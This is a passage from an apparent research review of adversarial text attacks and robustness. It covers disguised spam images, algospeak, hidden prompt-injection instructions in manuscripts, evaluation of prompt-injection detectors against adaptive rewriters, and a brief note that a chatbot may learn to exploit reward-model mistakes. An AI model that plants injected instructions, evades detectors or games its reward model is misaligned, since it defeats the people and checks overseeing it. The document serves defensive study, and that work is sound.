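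The researchers collected about 4 million images and found over 4,000 such advertisements. The advertisers had added noise, blurred parts of the picture or removed the color, which defeats filters that look for skin tones. Anyone could see the changes. Of these images, 35.6% got past all four detectors in the study, including one from Google. The researchers counted only images that had already beaten at least one detector, so 35.6% isn't the success rate of everything the advertisers tried.

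The advertisers sometimes also disguised their contact details with jargon, emojis and characters that sound alike, apparently to get past software that reads text in images. Customers had to decode these details too, so the disguise had to be hard for software to read while staying easy for people to understand.

Yuan and colleagues knew of no real case of anyone using the nearly invisible noise that researchers study. But their search tool was partly a neural network, so well-chosen noise might have hidden an image from it too.

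### Coded language

Social media users do something similar with words. *#thyghgapp* (2016) covers 2.5 million Instagram posts from communities that promote eating disorders. Instagram had blocked searches for some of their hashtags and put warnings on others, so members respelled them, as in the paper's title. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), posts with the new spellings mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicide more often than posts from the wider community.

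Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, found that unusual spellings became more common over time in over two million posts from a community of this kind. They also note that a shared way of writing builds solidarity and sets a group apart from outsiders. Some of the respelling may therefore have had little to do with moderation.

On TikTok, people write "seggs" for "sex" (*Algospeak as Register-Potential*, 2026). Language adapted to avoid automatic moderation is usually called "algospeak". *Exploring Mental Health Content Moderation and Well-Being Tools on Social Media Platforms* reports that coded mental-health terms bypassed moderation on TikTok, Tumblr and Instagram. Many people who use such terms aren't abusive. *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms* describes algospeak as increasingly a form of resistance to moderation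 that users consider unjust, but warns that heavy disguise can obscure the message or keep its audience from finding it.

Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, tried to measure that trade-off. They found no large collection of real examples, so they wrote 20 false claims about COVID-19 and altered them in seven ways, changing up to about half of the words. Language models then had to say whether each claim was misinformation and, in a separate test, work out the original words. These are estimates for GPT-4o-mini:

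| Type of change | Changes before it misses half of the false claims | Changes before it can't recover half of the originals |
|---|---|---|
| Code words | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Emojis | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Abbreviations | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Paraphrases | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Sound-alike spellings | 5.2 | More than 5 |

Code words fooled the model fastest, but a single one was usually enough to stop it recovering the original. The second column is a poor guide to what people understand, because no people took part and the test required the model to recover the original wording almost exactly. Readers can understand a paraphrase without guessing which words it replaced, so the low figure for paraphrases is weak evidence of whether the message survived.

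Much of this coded language replaces one word with another, but the replacement is usually a misspelling, an emoji or an unrelated word that the audience has learned to decode, such as "cornucopia" for "homophobia". No synonym table would pair those two words, and TextFooler's similarity filter would almost certainly reject the swap. These writers come closest to word substitution in practice, yet they break its main rule, that the new word should mean the same as the old one to any reader.

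### Synonyms and hidden instructions in research papers

Plagiarism fits the model of a synonym-swapping attacker better. A plagiarist starts from another person's text, wants to keep its meaning and doesn't want readers to notice anything. In 2021, Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov reported that published research papers contained odd phrases such as "counterfeit consciousness" in place of "artificial intelligence". They suspected that the writers had used paraphrasing software.

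If so, this is a real case of synonym substitution, which counts against the claim that nobody does it. Like many of PWWS's swaps, these use synonyms for the wrong sense of a word, as when "counterfeit" replaces "artificial". But paraphrasing software typically replaces words throughout a text, and it doesn't need to query a detector or keep the changes few. The results were also conspicuous to anyone who knew the subject, yet they still got into print.

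In another case, the writers did have to hide the attack. Nikkei Asia reported in July 2025 that 17 research manuscripts contained instructions, in white text or extremely small type, telling AI tools to review them favorably. One author defended this as a countermeasure against reviewers who lazily rely on AI. The technique is called prompt injection, and hiding it mattered because a human reviewer might read the same file. But the attack added text and left the visible wording unchanged, so a test based on synonym swaps wouldn't reveal whether a model is vulnerable to it.

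### Attacks that nobody records

Collections of real attacks are an imperfect sample. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems. Academics carried out some of these attacks without malice, a few of them against live systems. The academic cases show that an attack is possible, but not that any criminal would want to carry it out.

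Records of real attacks probably overstate the share that are crude, and this error is hard to correct. "V|agra" is easy to spot in a spam folder, but a message that got through because of one well-chosen synonym looks like an ordinary mistake by the filter. Companies see far more attacks than outside researchers do but publish little about them, partly because the details would help attackers. The accounts of Gmail's and Facebook's filters both come from the companies' own employees.

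Attackers may also use easy tricks only while they work. Spammers changed their methods each time filters improved, and if filters learn to handle every kind of misspelling, rewording may become more attractive. But attackers wouldn't necessarily swap single words, since chatbots can rewrite whole messages.

### Edits with no attacker

Text also changes for innocent reasons, and a model should cope with those changes even if nobody attacks it. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, tested 42 models on edits that people had made to Wikipedia. They used nine reading tests in which a model answers questions about a Wikipedia passage. If they could match a passage in the article's edit history, they replaced it with the version that followed an edit. They kept a passage only if the expected answers to at least one question still appeared in the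 new text.

The edits included corrections to style and grammar, added detail, updated facts and some vandalism. On SQuAD, an older and fairly easy test, they barely affected BERT and similar models. The largest relative loss in performance was 3.06%, on questions whose answer was in the passage. Thirteen newer language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, lost more on the other seven tests. Their average relative loss ranged from 3.9% on yes-or-no questions to 22.2% on DROP, which requires counting, arithmetic and comparing numbers.

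The DROP figure may be too high. Answers in DROP are often numbers, and an edit can change the correct number while the old one still appears elsewhere in the passage. A model that gives the new answer would then be marked wrong. Two people, with a third to settle disagreements, checked 210 edited SQuAD passages that had caused errors and found that a reader could still get the correct answer from 86% of them. The check included no DROP passages. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the language models may have seen the test data during training, which could have raised their scores on the original passages and made the losses look larger.

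An edit's size had little or no relation to whether it caused an error, while its location mattered more. In a comparison on SQuAD, the sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of the cases where every model stayed right, but in only 34.5% of the cases where at least one went wrong. A limit on the number of changed words is therefore a poor measure of how hard an edit is for a model, even without an attacker.

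Training on edited passages reduced the relative loss for DeBERTa-large, a later model of the same type as BERT, from 15.2% to 11.2% on a set of questions chosen because edits had caused errors. Wu and colleagues also trained models on 13 kinds of artificial change to characters and words. This made the models more robust to the Wikipedia edits too, and sometimes worked better than training on real edits. Artificial changes can evidently be useful for training even when they look little like real edits.

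## Does robustness to substitutions carry over to other attacks?

The Wikipedia results suggest that an unrealistic attack can be worth training against. If a model that resists synonym swaps also resists misspellings, padding and planted instructions, developers have a reason to test against synonym swaps even if no attacker uses them.

That argument could rest on the claim that training against substitutions protects a model from other attacks, or on the claim that a substitution test ranks models in the same order as other attacks would. Either claim could be true without the other. If synonym training halved every model's error rate on misspelled text, developers should use it, but a synonym test could still rank their models in the wrong order for misspelled text. A synonym test could also rank models correctly just because bigger models do better at everything, even if training on its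 examples protected against no other attack.

We can't assume that robustness to word substitutions carries over to other attacks. Gilmer and colleagues examined a digit classifier that withstood small changes to every pixel but failed completely when they changed the background.

### Misspellings as practice for synonyms

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested the claim about training in three fields, one of which was text. They trained DistilBERT for one round on ordinary text and four rounds on altered text, using either DeepWordBug's misspellings or TextFooler's swaps. They then attacked it with TextFooler and PWWS. The table gives accuracy under attack:

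| Dataset | Attack | Ordinary training | Trained on misspellings | Trained on TextFooler's swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News topics | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| News topics | PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

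PWWS gives the fairer comparison, because neither kind of training used it. Against PWWS, training on misspellings produced 36% to 56% of the improvement that training on TextFooler's swaps did. Extending the training from 5 rounds to 20 didn't close the gap. TextFooler takes its substitutes from embeddings and PWWS takes them from WordNet, so the benefit of training on swaps carried over well from one word source to another.

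Dyrmishi and colleagues class synonym swaps as realistic and misspellings as unrealistic. Chen and colleagues take roughly the opposite view in the Advbench paper, where their "real-world attack" relies on typos. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that swaps meet the standards Morris and colleagues set for meaning, grammar and not arousing suspicion. They also report that LanguageTool filtered out 87.4% of the successful misspellings but only 7.3% of the successful swaps. However, TextFooler's swaps often fail Morris and colleagues' standards, and a bad swap such as "urge" for "recommend" easily passes a spelling check.

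Training on misspellings helped somewhat against synonyms. Anyone who thinks real attackers misspell words needs the reverse test, but Dyrmishi and colleagues didn't attack the synonym-trained model with misspellings. Their results can't show whether synonym training would help a filter catch "V|agra".

The results were more extreme in the other two fields, botnet detection and malware detection. For botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, the researchers trained the detector on altered traffic records that broke the rules real traffic has to obey. Its accuracy under a realistic attack still rose to 100% on all three datasets, including one where it had been 0%. On malware, training on unrealistic examples raised accuracy under attack only from 76.3% to 76.8%, and using four times as many made no difference. Training on the realistic attack itself raised it to 95.2%.

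Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute these differences to how each attack moves an input within the model, which represents inputs as lists of numbers. They argue that unrealistic examples help if they move the input in the same direction as realistic ones and about as far. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, the realistic and unrealistic malware attacks scored only 0.39, and the realistic attack moved its inputs roughly 2,000 times as far as the unrealistic one.

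This fits the failure on malware but doesn't explain why text did worse than botnets. Text scored about as high on direction (0.89 and 0.92) as botnets did (0.88 to 0.97), and its distances matched better. A shared weakness may be a better explanation. Both botnet attacks made their biggest change to the same number, the amount of data sent from one port, so fixing that weakness could have stopped both. TextFooler and DeepWordBug also overlap, since both start with the words that influence the model most.

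### What a model learns from synonyms

A model that relies less on single words should be harder to fool with any attack that damages a few of them. In an example from *SemRoDe* (Formento, Feng and colleagues, 2024), an attacker could change the model's classification of a film review by replacing one word before the paper's training method was applied, but had to replace four afterwards.

Training can also make a model's scores change more gradually as the text changes. Suppose the correct label's score exceeds the runner-up's by m, and this lead shrinks by at most K for each unit of distance that the model's internal representation of the text moves. Then no edit that moves the representation less than m/K can change the answer. For example, if m is 0.6 and K is 0.2, the answer can't change within a distance of 3, whether the edit is a synonym, a typo or a new clause. But synonym training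 may lower K only in the directions that synonyms move the representation, and an inserted paragraph may move it much further than 3.

Training on altered texts can fail even against the attack that produced them. When Formento and colleagues simply added TextFooler's altered film reviews to BERT's training data, its accuracy under TextFooler fell from 13.8% to 11.8%, though RoBERTa's rose from 12.0% to 21.4%. Their own method adds a penalty for representing altered texts, as a group, differently from the originals. With this penalty, BERT scored 39.0% under TextFooler after training on TextFooler's swaps, and 38.2% after training on PWWS's. So a model doesn't have to overfit to one synonym table. However, these tests cover only word-level attacks with similar search methods.

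Robustness to substitutions can also fail on sentences close to those in the test. *Double Perturbation* (2021) first changes the test sentence, then looks for a synonym swap that flips the model's answer on the new sentence. It reports that replacing up to six words at random was enough to find a vulnerable sentence in 15% to 25% of cases, even for models trained to be robust. Certificates have the same limitation, because each one covers a single text.

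A model can also learn to ignore changes that matter. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) tests this with an attack that replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the model wrongly keeps its answer. For example, BERT was 97.6% confident that two questions about analog and digital systems were duplicates, even after "difference" became "sameness" in one of them. An attacker could exploit this by changing one word in a harmless text to make it harmful.

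When BERT was trained with SAFER's random synonym replacements to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%, but that of antonym attacks rose from 56% to 63%. For RoBERTa, the antonym rate rose from 56% to 67%.

The word lists may partly explain the higher antonym rate. Chen, Ji and Evans say they took synonyms from GloVe embeddings and don't mention counter-fitting, the step that pushes antonyms apart. If they left it out, the training may have taught the models that some opposites are interchangeable. Another form of synonym training, A2T, cut the synonym rate for BERT to 22% without raising the antonym rate. Training on synonyms and antonyms together brought the synonym rate to 26% and the antonym rate to 34%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. So developers can avoid the side effect, but they lose some of SAFER's protection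 against synonym substitutions.

### Replaced words and inserted sentences

The attacks so far all edit existing words. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) also tests inserted text. It covers three kinds of model that score text: retrievers, which find passages for a search query; rerankers, which order those passages; and reward models, which rate a chatbot's replies during its training.

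In the editing attacks, a program alters an irrelevant passage or a bad reply until it scores higher than a good one. It can make simple changes to letters and words, use the model's gradients to choose swaps (HotFlip), or take plausible replacements from a language model, much as BERT-Attack does. In the main injection attack, the program inserts an unrelated sentence into a good text and succeeds if the text's score goes up. For retrievers and rerankers, the researchers also inserted the search query into irrelevant passages.

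They trained the models on several kinds of altered input and tested each against all the attacks. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the average number of edits the language-model swaps needed, so higher is better. The second is the share of inserted sentences that raised the score, so lower is better.

| Training | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34, 31.2% | 88, 21.1% | 49, 2.3% |
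| Simple edits | 39, 29.5% | 115, 23.0% | 71, 1.8% |
| HotFlip swaps | 35, 30.2% | 111, 21.8% | 76, 2.0% |
| Small changes to word vectors | 36, 28.2% | 91, 20.1% | 66, 2.0% |
| Inserted text | 34, 10.2% | 83, 0.2% | 74, 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 34, 29.6% | 88, 21.1% | 61, 2.2% |
| All except paraphrases | 44, 10.4% | 116, 0.3% | 83, 0.03% |

None of the training used language-model swaps, so the results against those swaps measure how well protection carries over to a new editing attack. Training on simple edits or HotFlip helped rerankers and reward models considerably, and retrievers a little. Neither helped much against inserted sentences, and insertions even succeeded more often against rerankers trained more intensively on simple edits. The weak protection against insertions is understandable, because a model can learn to cope with a damaged word without learning to ignore an irrelevant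 sentence.

Protection carried over better from insertions to swaps than from swaps to insertions, but only for reward models. Training them on inserted text raised the number of swaps an attacker needed from 49 to 74, almost as much as HotFlip training did. Training rerankers on inserted text made swap attacks on them slightly easier.

These gains only slow the attacker down. The language-model swaps still succeeded more than 90% of the time against every model in the table. However, the program could test 256 candidates at each of 512 steps, far more than most outsiders could. Some of these successes may also be correct rankings, because enough swaps can make an irrelevant passage relevant.

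The chatbot that a reward model helps train is also an adaptive attacker, since it can write anything and may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Tamber and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 once with an ordinary reward model and once with one that had received the combined training. An AI judge preferred the chatbot trained with the robust reward model in about 46% of comparisons and the other chatbot in 40% to 43%, and the rest were ties. The improvement is modest, and it can't be credited to the edits alone because the combined training also included inserted text.

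### Training on sentences that nobody could write

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes a detector for prompt injection. The detector checks each sentence an AI agent retrieves and removes any that look like planted instructions. An existing language model turns the sentence and its context into a vector (a list of numbers), which a small classifier then labels.

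Attackers can reword an instruction in many ways, so the researchers tried a substitute for rewording that takes less work. During training, they shifted the vectors of malicious sentences slightly in the direction that most increased the detector's error. The shifted vectors may not match any sentence a person could write, but the researchers hoped the detector would still learn to recognize reworded instructions. For comparison, they also trained it on real paraphrases, using a language model to write up to 21 versions of each instruction.

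To test the detector, Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote the planted instructions over six rounds, using feedback from the defended agent, which ran on GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack and the share of attacks that succeeded, on two benchmarks. The percentages in the first column are the weights given to altered examples in training.

| Detector | AgentDojo: tasks | AgentDojo: attacks | AgentDyn: tasks | AgentDyn: attacks |
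|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| Ordinary training | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| Shifted vectors, 1% | 49.4% | 4.2% | 24.7% | 6.9% |
| Paraphrases, 1% | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| Shifted vectors, 5% | 44.0% | 2.1% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrases, 5% | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

As hoped, shifted vectors worked almost as well as real paraphrases. But the detector had already stopped most attacks before this training. On AgentDojo, a weight of 0.5% lowered the attack success rate further, to 6.6%, without reducing the number of tasks the agent completed, but higher weights did reduce it. On AgentDyn, which has longer and more complex tasks, a weight of 0.1% made the agent more vulnerable, and a weight of 5% made it almost useless.

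A detector can also stop more attacks just by removing more text, so Liu and colleagues tested the ordinary detector with a lower threshold for removing a sentence. On AgentDyn, this brought attacks down to 6.9%, the same as shifted vectors at 1%, but the agent completed only 18.3% of its tasks instead of 24.7%. The training therefore seems to do more than make the detector remove more text. However, the benchmark appears to have only 60 tasks, so the difference is about four. Raising the threshold, which should have let more legitimate text through, also lowered the completion rate, so chance clearly affects these figures.

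This is good evidence that unrealistic training can protect against realistic rewording. A synonym table might not work as well, because the vectors can shift in directions that no synonym would move them.

### Do substitution tests rank models correctly?

No published study appears to have checked whether models rank in the same order on a substitution test as they do against human or adaptive attackers. Such a study could report a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

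Unrealistic tests can rank models well in at least one other setting. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) looked for fast ways to predict how well chat models resist a much slower collection of automated attacks. Altering the prompt's embeddings, which no user could do, and directly asking for the harmful content both worked well. The rank correlation reached 0.94 with about a thousandth of the computation. Direct requests rarely succeeded, so even a weak test can rank models well. But these tests and the slower attacks all aim to make a chat model produce harmful text, while a synonym test on film reviews has a different goal.

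The closest evidence on text edits comes from Lan and colleagues, who tested 30 decision models on both edited texts and prompt injection. Edits succeeded least often against GLiNER2.5-Decide, at 11.4%, but injected instructions made it give the attacker's chosen answer 55.3% of the time. This model is an extreme case and a weak one, getting only about half of the unedited questions right.

The other models don't show a clear relationship either. Across all 30, the rank correlation between the share of accuracy lost to edits and the share lost to injection is about 0.10, or −0.16 without the six models that the researchers used to select the attacks. Resistance to edits therefore gave almost no information about resistance to injection. The edits included changes to characters and whole sentences as well as word swaps, so this isn't a pure test of substitution.

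Results for TextFooler alone are available for only six models, including Jev, which the attacks were tuned on. Among the other five, the models that TextFooler fooled less often tended to be more vulnerable to prompt injection (rank correlation −0.9). TextFooler fooled OpenJEV least often (4.5%) and KEV most often (13.2%), while prompt injection produced the attacker's chosen answer on 82.5% of OpenJEV's questions and 18.3% of KEV's. With five models, a correlation this strong in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence.

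Even a test that uses the right kind of attack can misjudge individual systems. Liu and colleagues tested 11 defenses, including their own, against both a fixed prompt injection and the adaptive rewriter. On AgentDojo, the rank correlation between the two sets of success rates is 0.69. The fixed attack never succeeded against two of the defenses, but the rewriter succeeded against one of them 8.0% of the time and against the other, PIGuard, 26.7% of the time. The adaptive test can also understate a system's vulnerability, since it succeeded less than half as often as the fixed attack against a defense called Segment.

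Spam or abuse detection would be a good place to test whether a model's rank on synonym swaps predicts how well it resists human attackers, because both can target the same filters. Researchers would need many more than five models. They would also have to compare the substitution test with accuracy on unaltered messages, because the test would add nothing to the ranking if accuracy predicted resistance to human attackers just as well.
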